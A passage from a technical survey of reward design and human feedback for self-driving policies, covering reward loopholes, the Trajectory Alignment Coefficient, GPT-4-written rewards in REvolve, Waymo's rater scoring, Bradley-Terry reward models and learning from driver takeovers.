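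The terms also have different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against a late arrival. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If each kilometre brought a net benefit of $1 and deaths were the only cost, the indifference calculation would give one death every 11.6 million km. The result is only as good as the dollar figure for a kilometre, but people outside the engineering team could at least debate that figure.

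Knox and colleagues suggest a test for loopholes once a policy has learned something undesirable. The designer takes the recorded trajectory, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Their one example from driving is the racing car that kept to the middle of the track.

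The last check is for a full written description, because the discount factor, the length of a step and the events that end a drive all affect which policy is best. In LeTS-Drive, for instance, parking scores −120 only if running out of time counts as the end of the drive. Knox and colleagues had to treat it that way for their calculation, although the system did not.

### Tuning by trial and error

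Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained policy drove well enough.

Tuning of this kind makes the reward depend on the conditions in which the engineer tested it. A collision weight that works well with one learning algorithm after a day of training may produce reckless or timid driving with a different algorithm, or after a month of training. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one the engineer used while tuning.

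*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens. The true measure of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A policy learns slowly from so little information, so experts search by hand for a denser reward that speeds up learning and still produces a policy that does well on the true measure. Computational experiments confirmed that such a reward can overfit, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it but poorly with others. Booth and colleagues then watched experts design rewards and found overfitting there too.

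They also found a more basic mistake. The experts tended to score each situation and action separately by how good it seemed, but reinforcement learning maximises the sum of those scores. Suppose an engineer gives a car 1 point for each second that it is centred in its lane and 100 points for arriving. Each number looks sensible on its own, but a car that stays centred throughout a ten-minute trip earns 700 points, while one that dawdles and takes twenty minutes earns 1,300.

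Knox and colleagues consider two kinds of trial and error legitimate. Designers can tune shaping terms freely if they keep them separate from the true reward, because shaping is only there to help the car learn. They can also revise the true reward when watching the car teaches them something about what they want. For example, an engineer might see the car stop safely but frighteningly late and realise that passengers care about the timing. But raising a weight in the true reward only because the current algorithm then learns faster moves the reward away from the task.

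### Scoring a reward against a person's choices

The preference check uses one pair of trajectories. An obvious extension is to collect many pairs, ask a person which trajectory in each is better, and count how often the reward agrees. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) does this. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

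P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person considers equal. TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. If the reward matches the person on 12 of 15 pairs and ranks the other three the opposite way, TAC is 9/15, or 0.6. An engineer can recalculate TAC after each change of weight without training a policy.

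Muslimani and colleagues tested whether this helps. They recruited 11 people who use reinforcement learning professionally or in research, all with a master's degree or doctorate. The task was Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which a policy has to land a small craft between two flags. Its reward has eight weights. One researcher acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs with the expert's choices. The participants then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Everyone could see the return of each trajectory under the current weights, but only six participants also saw the TAC score.

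Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five participants' rewards. People who saw TAC also reported a 30% lower mental workload, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The group without TAC had five people, and its average and standard error were both 0.20. This suggests that one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. One more participant with a working reward would have doubled the group's average. An agent trained on Lunar Lander's standard reward lands on the pad every time, so even with help, experienced practitioners wrote rewards that did much worse than a known good one. Driving involves more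 attributes than Lunar Lander, and no good reward for it is known.

The same team also let a program choose the weights by maximising a smoothed version of TAC on the 148 comparisons, a form of learning a reward from human choices. It reached 70% in Lunar Lander, about as good as the participants who had seen TAC. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the program learned weights for overtaking and collisions from 118 comparisons, which the researchers derived from measures such as the number of collisions instead of asking raters. Comparisons favouring aggression gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and collisions almost none, while those favouring timidity gave overtaking none and collisions 2.4. The terms in the formula stayed the same, but the change in weights made the timid drivers hit fewer cars and finish further back, as intended.

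TAC measures whether a reward ranks drives correctly, but a high TAC does not make the reward safe. On a ten-kilometre trip, the reward that gives 1 point per kilometre and takes off 100 for a crash scores a completed drive at 10, a parked car at 0 and a crash halfway at −95, which is the order people would choose. TAC is therefore 1 on any set of pairs drawn from those three, yet the reward scores driving with a crash every 100 km no worse than staying parked. To expose the fault, the designer would have to include a pair such as a parked car and a 300 km drive that ends in a crash, which the reward scores at 200.

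### Letting a language model write the reward

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, had a language model, GPT-4, write the rewards and asked people only to judge the resulting driving. GPT-4 received a description of the task and wrote 16 rewards as short computer programs. The researchers trained a policy on each reward in AirSim, a driving simulator. Ten evaluators then each watched 20 pairs of clips, chose the better clip in each pair and ticked boxes for what was good or bad about the driving. The researchers used the Elo system, which is also used to rank chess players, to turn these choices into a score for each reward.

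GPT-4 made the next generation of rewards from the best of these, using the evaluators' comments. It either changed one term of a successful reward or combined terms from two. In one example, the evaluators liked everything except the steering. The existing bonus for smoothness fell exponentially as the variation in steering grew, and GPT-4 squared the variation inside the exponent. This reduced the bonus less for small corrections and more for swerving. With the other constant in the formula set to 1, the share of the bonus earned rose from 61% to 78% for steering that varied by half the allowed amount, and fell from 14% to 2% for steering that varied by twice the allowed amount.

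Each pair of clips lasts a little over a minute. The first version of the study ran five generations, with 1,000 pairs and about 20 hours of viewing. Training each generation took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours, or 4,000 processor-hours in all. The later version ran seven generations, with 1,400 pairs, about 27 hours of viewing and 5,600 processor-hours for a full run. In both versions, people spent little time viewing compared with the computing time, about one hour for every 200 processor-hours.

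The researchers also ran a version without human feedback, REvolve Auto. It selected rewards using a fitness formula that people had written in advance, and GPT-4 received training statistics instead of comments. For comparison, they tuned an expert's four-term reward by trying 17 sets of weights. Changing only the weights produced policies with fitness from 0.26 to 0.65. The table gives the best fitness for each approach and the Elo ratings from a new group of evaluators.

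| Driver | Fitness | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.90 | 1586 |
| REvolve, with human feedback | 0.84 | 1575 |
| REvolve Auto, without it | 0.81 | 1529 |
| Expert's reward, tuned | 0.65 | 1397 |

REvolve with human feedback improved on the expert's reward by 0.19, and the automatic version improved on it by 0.16. Human feedback therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gain. The Elo gap of 46 points corresponds to evaluators preferring the version with human feedback in about 57% of comparisons. The gap is also fragile, because under the study's settings a single win between two equally rated drivers moves them 32 points apart. The first version of the study ran the whole process with only one random seed (one set of chance events), and the later version used only two.

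Two results suggest that the benefit is still real. The automatic version selected its rewards with the same formula that produced the fitness scores, yet it came second. Hazra and colleagues also tested two other tasks, a running humanoid and a robotic hand, and a rival search method called Eureka. Evaluators rated the version with human feedback higher in all six comparisons, though the gap was smallest for REvolve in driving.

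One likely reason is that the evaluators' colleagues had already defined most of what good driving meant in this simulator before the evaluators saw any driving. The task description given to GPT-4 required the car to travel at between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, stay near the centre of the road, keep moving and drive smoothly. The fitness formula used nearly the same speed range and also scored distance from the intended path. The experiment therefore measures what comparisons add to a detailed human specification. It can't show how well the system would do without human judgement.

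The fitness formula itself is a poor measure of safety. When the researchers trained a policy with REvolve's best reward in heavier traffic, it lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000. Yet the policy's fitness score was 0.68 and the human's was 0.75. When such different drivers score so closely, a difference of 0.03 is hard to interpret.

REvolve's rewards are readable programs, so anyone can run Knox and colleagues' checks on the best one. That program subtracts 100 for a collision and 10 for driving below 4.5 metres per second, but its last line limits the total for each step to between −1 and 1. A collision and a single step of slow driving therefore each lose the car 1 point. The collision also ends the episode and forfeits later rewards, which discourages crashing. But a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway through 1,000 steps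 still earns about 498 points, while a parked car loses a point at every step.

The same limit affects ordinary driving. The speed term alone can reach about 1.76, and whenever it exceeds 1, the car gets the maximum reward no matter how poorly it keeps its lane or how sharply it jerks the wheel. The evaluators had no practical way to notice this because they saw only half-minute clips of the driving, not the formula.

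## Asking people to rate or compare driving

REvolve's evaluators watched two clips and picked the better one. Hazra and colleagues could instead have asked them to rate one clip at a time out of ten. A rating places a single drive on a scale, while a comparison only puts two drives in order.

Suppose a rater watches a self-driving car wait behind a cyclist, then watches it squeeze past with half a metre to spare. If the rater says waiting was better, the developer learns which behaviour to strengthen, but not whether waiting was good driving, since the better of two drives can still be bad. If the rater instead scores the drives 9 and 3, the developer learns the same order and also that the first drive was good and the second wasn't. This only works if each rater uses the scale consistently from day to day and different raters use it the same way.

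### What each kind of answer is worth

Comparing driving is usually easier than rating it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes comparisons as less prone to bias and inconsistency than ratings, but notes that each comparison carries little information. A choice between A and B can carry at most one bit, while a whole-number rating from 0 to 10 can carry almost three and a half.

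Driving researchers favour comparisons for similar reasons. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that people can often tell which of two traffic situations is more dangerous, but find it much harder to give either one a collision probability. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of 5,730 pairs of trajectories. They used pairs because they knew of no widely accepted rubric for trade-offs such as leaving the lane slightly to get round a stopped vehicle.

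The evidence that comparisons save time is weaker. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging videos of computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds faster with comparisons than with rating scales. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the eight participants were not significantly faster with comparisons, though they found them more natural. People judging driving clips spend most of their time watching. Comparing two 30-second clips takes 30 seconds more viewing than rating one, which outweighs a six-second saving on the answer.

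Ratings can also change when people see two things together. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 of language models' answers. Some people saw one answer at a time, and others saw two side by side. The two methods gave inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people notice different qualities when they have something to compare. Developers therefore can't assume that ratings and comparisons measure the same thing.

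*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) recommends using ratings first and comparisons later to pick the best few items from a large pool on a limited budget. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones, but they are poor at ordering items of similar quality. Comparisons do that well, but early on they often waste effort on questions such as which of the two worst items is better. A developer with 64 candidate trajectories needs 64 ratings to rate each one once, but 2,016 comparisons to compare every pair. Once ratings have narrowed the candidates to three, only three pairs remain.

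Goldberger and Rudi tested their method in simulation, without real raters. They wanted to choose the best items, so the average quality of the pool didn't matter to them, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether a car is fit for the road. Ratings suit that decision and a first pass through very different candidates. Comparisons work better later, when the remaining candidates are all decent and nobody can write down why one is better.

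### How Waymo's raters score a rare scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large rating exercise at Waymo. The dataset has 4,021 recordings of rare scenes, each 20 seconds long. Waymo found the scenes with automated filters and a manual check. It published ratings for the 479 scenes in the validation set and kept those for the 1,505 test scenes private for a competition. The rating procedure has four steps.

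1. A rater watches the whole recording, works out what the car should do, and goes back to the earliest moment at which the event is visible to the cameras. The instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already started to respond, for example by braking. The rater notes the reason for the choice.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by features such as speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples a varied selection, typically including the leftmost, middle and rightmost paths. Usually fewer than 12 remain.
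3. The rater picks three of them. At least one has to be good driving, and the others should represent different choices that may be worse.
4. The rater scores each five-second path, starting from 10 and taking off points for faults.

The validation and test sets needed 5,952 ratings, at three paths per scene. Raters see the camera images, a map and the positions of other road users, and can skip ahead to check how each path would have fitted the traffic that followed. This helps them spot collisions, but it also gives them information the driver didn't have. A plan to pass the cyclist looks sensible if the oncoming driver turned off and reckless if that driver carried on, even though the two scenes looked identical when the car had to decide. The recorded traffic also doesn't react to the path being rated.

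### Testing the rubric

A path loses 2 points for a major infraction (a fault in safety, legality or reaction time) and 1 point for a minor infraction (unnecessary braking or inefficient progress). The possible scores below assume that each of the five dimensions counts once.

| Score | Infractions |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 9 | One minor |
| 8 | One major, or two minor |
| 7 | One major and one minor |
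| 6 | Two major, or one major and two minor |
| 5 | Two major and one minor |
| 4 | Three major, or two major and two minor |
| 3 | Three major and one minor |
| 2 | All five |

Song and colleagues complained that Waymo had published no rubric, so nobody outside the company could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. WOD-E2E does include a rubric, but under it very different faults can lead to the same score. A path with one safety infraction scores 8, and so does a path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Both are well above 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

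The safety dimension covers both collisions and near misses, so a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8. In practice, a path that ends in a crash would often involve a late reaction too, which lowers its score to 6, still at the threshold. A path that avoids the crash by crossing a double yellow line, but also brakes needlessly and hesitates, scores 6 too.

Raters can correct for this by taking off extra points at their discretion, but as Xu and colleagues word the rule, it applies when a path has several faults at once. Read literally, it allows an extra deduction for the slow path that brakes needlessly, but not for the path with a single safety fault. Experienced raters presumably don't give a crash an 8, even though the scoring allows it. But the rubric then depends on their unwritten judgement in the cases where a mistake matters most. A fixed deduction of five points for any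 collision would put every crash below the threshold.

The five dimensions also leave out comfort, apart from needless braking. Comfort would be hard to add because raters watch a screen and can't feel the car move. Song and colleagues left a comfort measure out of their analysis because people can't judge comfort reliably by eye.

### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A new driving policy will rarely plan a path identical to one of the three that raters scored. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) estimates a rating for the new path from its distance to those three, so developers can test any number of policies without asking the raters again.

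At a given moment, the score that a plan earns from one rated path is

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δ_lng / τ_lng, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Here s is the path's rating, and Δ_lng and Δ_lat are the plan's distances from the path lengthwise and sideways. The limits τ_lng and τ_lat define a rectangle around the path, which Waymo calls the trust region. A plan inside the rectangle gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls by a factor of ten each time d grows by 1.

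For a path that starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, the sideways limit is 1.0 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The lengthwise limits are four times as large. The limits shrink at lower starting speeds, and below 1.4 metres per second they are half as large. For a car following the cyclist at 5 metres per second, the limits after three seconds are about 0.7 metres sideways and 2.75 metres lengthwise.

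Xu and colleagues take the highest of the three scores at three seconds and again at five, average the two, and raise the average to 4 if it is lower. Suppose one path is rated 10, another is rated 7, and the third is too far away to matter. At three seconds, the plan is 1.2 metres to the side of the path rated 10, which is beyond that path's limit of 1.0 metres, but it is within the limits of the path rated 7.

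| Time | From the path rated 10 | From the path rated 7 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 seconds | 10 (inside the limits) | 7 at most | 10 |
| Average | | | 8.5 |

A plan can contain a serious error and still score full marks under the formula. At 40 km/h, a plan that stops two metres too late, as in the emergency-braking example from Shang and colleagues, is within the four-metre limit and earns full marks even if it hits the vehicle in front. Waymo made the lengthwise limits generous because cameras measure depth imprecisely. RFS also checks the plan's position at only two moments, so a plan that hits a pedestrian after two seconds and returns to the good path by three seconds can still score 10.

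In another example from Xu and colleagues, the plan turns right where all three rated paths turn left and gets the minimum score of 4.

### The highest-scoring path or the closest one

Waymo has published two definitions of RFS. Xu and colleagues, who work at Waymo, take the maximum over all three rated paths. On Waymo's official competition page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, a plan takes its score from the closest rated path, with distance measured relative to the limits. Song and colleagues, and Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) in *MTR-VP*, follow the page's wording in describing the score as coming from the closest path.

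In the worked example, using the highest available score and using the closest path's score both give 8.5, provided the path rated 10 is the closest after five seconds. If the second path were rated 5 instead of 7, the results would differ. After three seconds, the highest available score would be 6.3, from the better path, but the closest path would give 5. The final scores would be 8.2 using the highest score and 7.5 using the closest path.

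The two definitions also differ in how they apply the minimum. Xu and colleagues apply it to every plan, while Waymo's competition page applies it only to plans outside all the trust regions. Oddly, under Waymo's version, a plan that closely follows a path rated 2 scores 2, while a plan unlike any path the raters scored gets 4.

Keskar and colleagues give a third version, in which the score starts to fall at an error of 0.5 and never falls by more than a factor of ten. For a plan 1.2 metres from a single path rated 10, Waymo's formula gives 6.3, while theirs gives 2.0, which is then raised to the minimum score of 4. Their competition results are unaffected because Waymo's server calculated them. But a team that computes RFS itself needs to state which version it used, especially since some developers now train policies on the score.

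### What the validation tested

Xu and colleagues checked RFS on a simple planner built on Google's Gemini model. They improved the planner in three steps, each of which they expected to help in rare scenes.

| Planner | RFS |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.14 |
| With training on the rare scenes | 7.22 |
| With several cameras as well | 7.30 |
| With several sampled plans as well | 7.39 |

The score rose each time, as the researchers expected. But nobody asked raters which of the four planners drove best, so the test doesn't show whether people would rank them the same way. The increases are also small. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, trained two planners that differed only in their random seed, and these scored 7.9982 and 7.9445 on Waymo's test set. That gap of 0.05 is more than half the size of each increase in the table.

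More worryingly, Keskar and colleagues' trained planner scored almost the same with blank images (7.341) as with real ones (7.343). It still received the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The best planner in Li and colleagues' results, a combination of two models, scored 8.046, only 0.7 points more than the one with blank images. The choice of critical moment may be part of the reason. If the car has already started to brake or swerve in the frame that the rater selects, its recent movement reveals the beginning of the right answer.

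Across 19 competition entries, Xu and colleagues also found only a mild relationship between RFS and average distance from a single reference path. One entry, WayNet, was among the best on distance but had a much lower RFS than most. The two measures therefore reward different things, but these results can't show which is closer to human opinion.

The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), adds a stronger test. In a simulator called Waymax, the car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. RFS identified the same best path as the simulator's measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the distance measure. Random guessing would match in 33% of cases if each scene offered its three rated paths.

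The result supports the raters' choice of the best path. It is weaker evidence about how well the formula scores plans that fall between the paths, because the simulated car drove only paths that raters had already scored. The simulator's measures, such as collisions, progress and leaving the road, are also automatic. The same supplement criticises PDMS for penalising cars that leave the road to avoid a crash, so agreement with a measure that includes leaving the road is questionable evidence for human judgement.

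### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparisons avoid the problem of what an 8 means, but the placement of the clips can influence the answer. If raters choose the left-hand clip 55% of the time when the two are equally good, a new policy that always appears on the left will win about 55 of 100 comparisons without driving any better. Placing the clips at random brings the expected result back to 50. Developers can also measure the bias by showing some pairs again with the sides swapped.

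Each of Song and colleagues' 1,166 test pairs contained a human driver's path and an artificial alternative, randomly labelled A or B. One of the paper's authors, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving, judged every pair. In 663 pairs, one path kept strictly to its lane and the other made more progress, and the annotator preferred the human's path in 91.7% of them. In the other 503, the paths differed only in progress, and the annotator preferred the human's path in 60.4%.

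The random labels hid which path was the human's, but the annotator knew how the team had built the pairs. The team also threw out pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so the results can't show how often two plans are about equally good. Because there was only one annotator, the team couldn't measure agreement between raters.

Blinding means hiding which system produced each clip, so that raters can't favour the one they expect to win. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used blinding to test a program that generates videos of traffic reacting to a car's manoeuvres. Both videos in a pair started from the same recorded scene and showed the same intended manoeuvre. Participants made 623 comparisons on each of four questions.

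| Question | Preferred ReactDrive |
|---|---|
| Do other road users react plausibly? | 96.0% |
| Does the car follow the intended manoeuvre? | 86.7% |
| Does the video look good? | 91.8% |
| Which is better overall? | 98.1% |

Separate questions help because a sharp picture can make bad driving look better. In some pairs, participants preferred a rival's picture quality but found the traffic in ReactDrive's video more believable. The figures combine five rival systems, so ReactDrive's lead over the best of them could be smaller than the overall result suggests. But ReactDrive lost only 25 of the comparisons about reactions. Even if a single rival won all 25, ReactDrive would still have beaten it 80% of the time, assuming each rival appeared in about 125 pairs.

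Blinding has limits in a study like this because some of the rival programs produced distorted vehicles. A participant who has seen a few of their videos may recognise another without a label.

### Turning comparisons into scores

A list of wins and losses is awkward to use, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each drive. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every trajectory a hidden score R and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

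P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if raters prefer A twice as often as B, the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose raters compare three ways of dealing with the cyclist, and each pair gets 15 votes.

| Preferred | Over | Votes | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing with a wide gap | Waiting | 10 of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
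| Waiting | Squeezing past | 10 of 15 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| Passing with a wide gap | Squeezing past | 12 of 15 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

Scores of 0.69 for the wide pass, 0 for waiting and −0.69 for squeezing past reproduce all three results exactly. Real votes rarely fit this well. If the wide pass had beaten squeezing past by 14 votes to 1, the gap between their scores would have to be 2.64, but the other two gaps add up to only 1.39. Fitting the model then gives the scores that make the whole set of votes most likely, which are 0.97, 0 and −0.97. They predict 10.9 votes for the winner in each of the first two pairs and 13.1 in the third.

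The gaps measure how consistently people choose, not how much the difference matters. Almost every rater would prefer a parked car to a crash. If those are the only two trajectories and all 15 votes go the same way, the odds are infinite and a larger gap always fits the votes better. As with TAC, agreement on which drive is better doesn't determine how large the crash penalty should be, so someone has to ask about risk directly or set the penalty by hand.

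### Training a reward model

People's scores cover only the trajectories they rated, so a reward model learns to predict scores for new ones from what happens in the drive. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes the standard method for a driving system, in which annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two trajectories.

A neural network gives a reward to each step of both trajectories, and the program adds up the steps to get two returns, R(A) and R(B). The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into P, the predicted chance that a person prefers A. The program then compares the prediction with the person's answer, y, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, using the loss

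L = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

If the returns are 2 for A and 1 for B, P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons, which pushes the preferred trajectory's return up and the other's down. The push is proportional to the error in the prediction, so a surprising answer changes the network more than an expected one.

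The rater judges the whole trajectory, but the network has to assign credit to individual steps. If a trajectory includes both late braking and a narrow gap, one comparison can't show which the rater disliked. The network can learn this only from many pairs in which the two faults occur separately.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on comparisons that weren't used to train it. The developer checks how often the model correctly predicts the person's choice and whether its probabilities are accurate. For example, people should agree with about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The developer can also check how a policy behaves after being trained with the reward model. The raw score doesn't indicate quality, because adding 100 points to every trajectory's score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged.

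Scoring each trajectory separately is also less accurate than comparing two directly. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, has a component that takes two videos together and predicts which is better. In a test on unfamiliar data, this gave a rank correlation of 0.655 with the correct order of the trajectories, compared with 0.325 for Bradley–Terry training. This component can't score a single video, so Robometer uses separate outputs to estimate progress and success in each one.

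The missing zero point can make the policy drive badly when trips differ in length. Suppose every comparison uses two ten-second clips, and the network learns a reward that is one point too high for each second. Both clips gain ten points, so the difference between them stays the same and no comparison can reveal the error. When the policy later trains on complete trips, the extra points reward the car for dawdling, just as a hand-written bonus for every second in the lane centre would. A reward that is one point too low per second would favour ending the trip early, even by crashing. To detect either error, the developer has to include pairs in which one drive is longer than the other, such as a quick trip and a slow one to the same destination.

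## Learning from drivers who take over

Unlike a rater, who judges driving after it has happened, a person behind the wheel can intervene during the drive. When the driver takes over, the developer learns that the driver didn't want what the car was doing, and can see from the log what the driver did instead.

The log doesn't show whether the car's plan was bad, because people also take over when they are nervous or want to go somewhere else. If the plan was bad, the correction should often have begun before the driver reacted, but the log shows only when it did begin. A developer who copies takeovers without accounting for both problems can end up with a car that drives too cautiously, or one that brakes as late as its drivers did.

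### From DAgger to HG-DAgger

Researchers first sought human corrections to reduce drift in imitation learning. In DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published in 2011, the half-trained policy does some of the driving, so that it drifts as it would on its own, and an expert says what to do in the positions it reaches. As Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* (2018), a weighted coin toss decides at every time step whether the car carries out the expert's action or the policy's, but the expert's action goes into the training data either way.

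People find it hard to drive with a steering wheel that works only some of the time. They feel a lag and may overcorrect, and the policy then learns from the overcorrections. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) therefore lets the human driver decide when to take control. The policy drives until the driver sees it getting into danger. The driver then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. HG-DAgger adds only these recoveries to the training data.

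Kelly and colleagues tested both methods on a two-lane road with a parked car roughly every 30 metres. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions, followed by five rounds of corrections with up to 2,000 new actions per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell from 85% to 44%, and the researchers suspect that the lag had started to spoil the corrections.

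HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to set a threshold for flagging risky situations later. Its policy consists of several networks, and the method records how much they disagree at the moment the person steps in. The threshold is the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers.

In the final round of HG-DAgger, the policy needed so little help that the expert supplied fewer than 2,000 actions. Takeovers become rarer as a policy improves, and they cluster where it is still weak. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), people corrected a policy in CARLA and needed to take over only at intersections and turns. The team flipped and rotated the camera images to reach 200,000 frames, although flipping an image also puts traffic on the wrong side of the road.

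Kelly and colleagues add in a footnote that their method doesn't suit tasks in which the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react, a serious restriction for driving on public roads.

### A correction that comes 1.5 seconds late

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary van, and the policy doesn't slow down. A good driver would start braking 25 metres from the van. The person in the car starts braking 1.5 seconds later.

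| Time | Gap | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 s | 25 m | Gentle braking (2.5 m/s²) from here would stop the car 5 m short |
| 0 s | 10 m | The driver takes over and brakes hard (6.25 m/s²) |
| 0.8 s | 4 m | Time to collision reaches its lowest point |
| 1.6 s | 2 m | The car stops |

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. It is 1.0 second when the driver starts braking, and it falls to 0.8 seconds over the next 0.8 seconds. It rises only when the deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared, divided by the gap, which is 10 m/s² at the moment of takeover.

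Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found the same pattern on real roads. They analysed takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The start of a human correction can therefore include the most dangerous moment of the episode.

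Plain imitation of the van log would teach the policy to brake too late. From the frame at −1.5 seconds, the recorded car continues at full speed for another 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, so training on that path pushes the policy towards the delay that caused the trouble. The frames after the takeover are more useful because they show how to stop from 10 metres away, but the car should never have been that close.

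When a driver takes over unprompted, a real driving log doesn't show how late they were, because there is no request from which to time the response. Simulator studies can time it because the car asks the driver to take over. Wang and Zhou cite one in which non-urgent handovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Wang and Zhou offer a partial substitute. They fitted a formula to the way people drove after 822 takeovers:

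braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × c / s^1.22

Here v is the car's speed, s the gap and c the closing speed, with the gap and closing speed taken 0.34 seconds earlier. For the van at −1.5 seconds it gives about 3 m/s², so by this standard the car should already have been braking. (A stationary van stretches the formula, which describes drivers following another vehicle.)

Drivers were more likely to take over after an assisted car closed a gap faster than the formula predicted. But adding this comparison with the formula to data on speeds and distances improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

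### Takeovers with nothing to correct

Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers and kept 6,206. They dropped the rest because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, or because the video didn't make the context clear. Using all 16,446 in training as complaints about the driving would mislabel many of them.

Reviewers had to watch the video to make that selection. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues try to automate it for robotaxis in *DRARL* (2025). Their program uses the policy's past experience to predict 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, the road user has done something very rare in that experience. The program treats the first such moment as the start of the takeover's cause. If it finds no such moment, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it. Otherwise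 it retrains the policy in a simulation built around the cause, where other road users can react.

The team recreated two kinds of real takeover in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and in the other, an overtaking car cuts in. The team trained on at most 5% of the cases and tested on all of them.

| Training | Pass rate, crossing | Pass rate, cut-in |
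|---|---|---|
| Replay of the log | 55% | 58% |
| Simulation from a random starting point | 49% | 50% |
| Simulation from the detected cause | 82% | 81% |

The policy barely improved when the simulation started at the takeover itself. This is good evidence that the useful training material comes earlier in the log, though starting as early as possible didn't work best either.

The evidence that the program recognises casual takeovers is much weaker. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as if a driver had casually taken over. The program correctly found no cause for a takeover in 92.5% of the frames and raised a false alarm in the rest. Real recordings contain many frames, and if each frame had an independent 7.5% chance of a false alarm, 54% of ten-frame recordings would contain at least one. Ignoring everything more than 20 metres away cut the false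 alarms to 7 in 2,400, but a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds.

The program also looks only for strange behaviour by others. If the car misses its turning while everyone around it drives normally, the program would find no cause and discard the takeover.

Developers can also estimate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to predict the next scene and its reward, and another to predict a crash. Starting from the moment of an intervention, the two models simulate the results of the policy's own choices, and the developer compares the predicted reward with the reward under human control. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. The experiment also took place in a simulator where people intervened at set intervals instead of when they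 saw a problem, so it is a poor guide to needless takeovers in traffic.

### Training on takeovers from production cars

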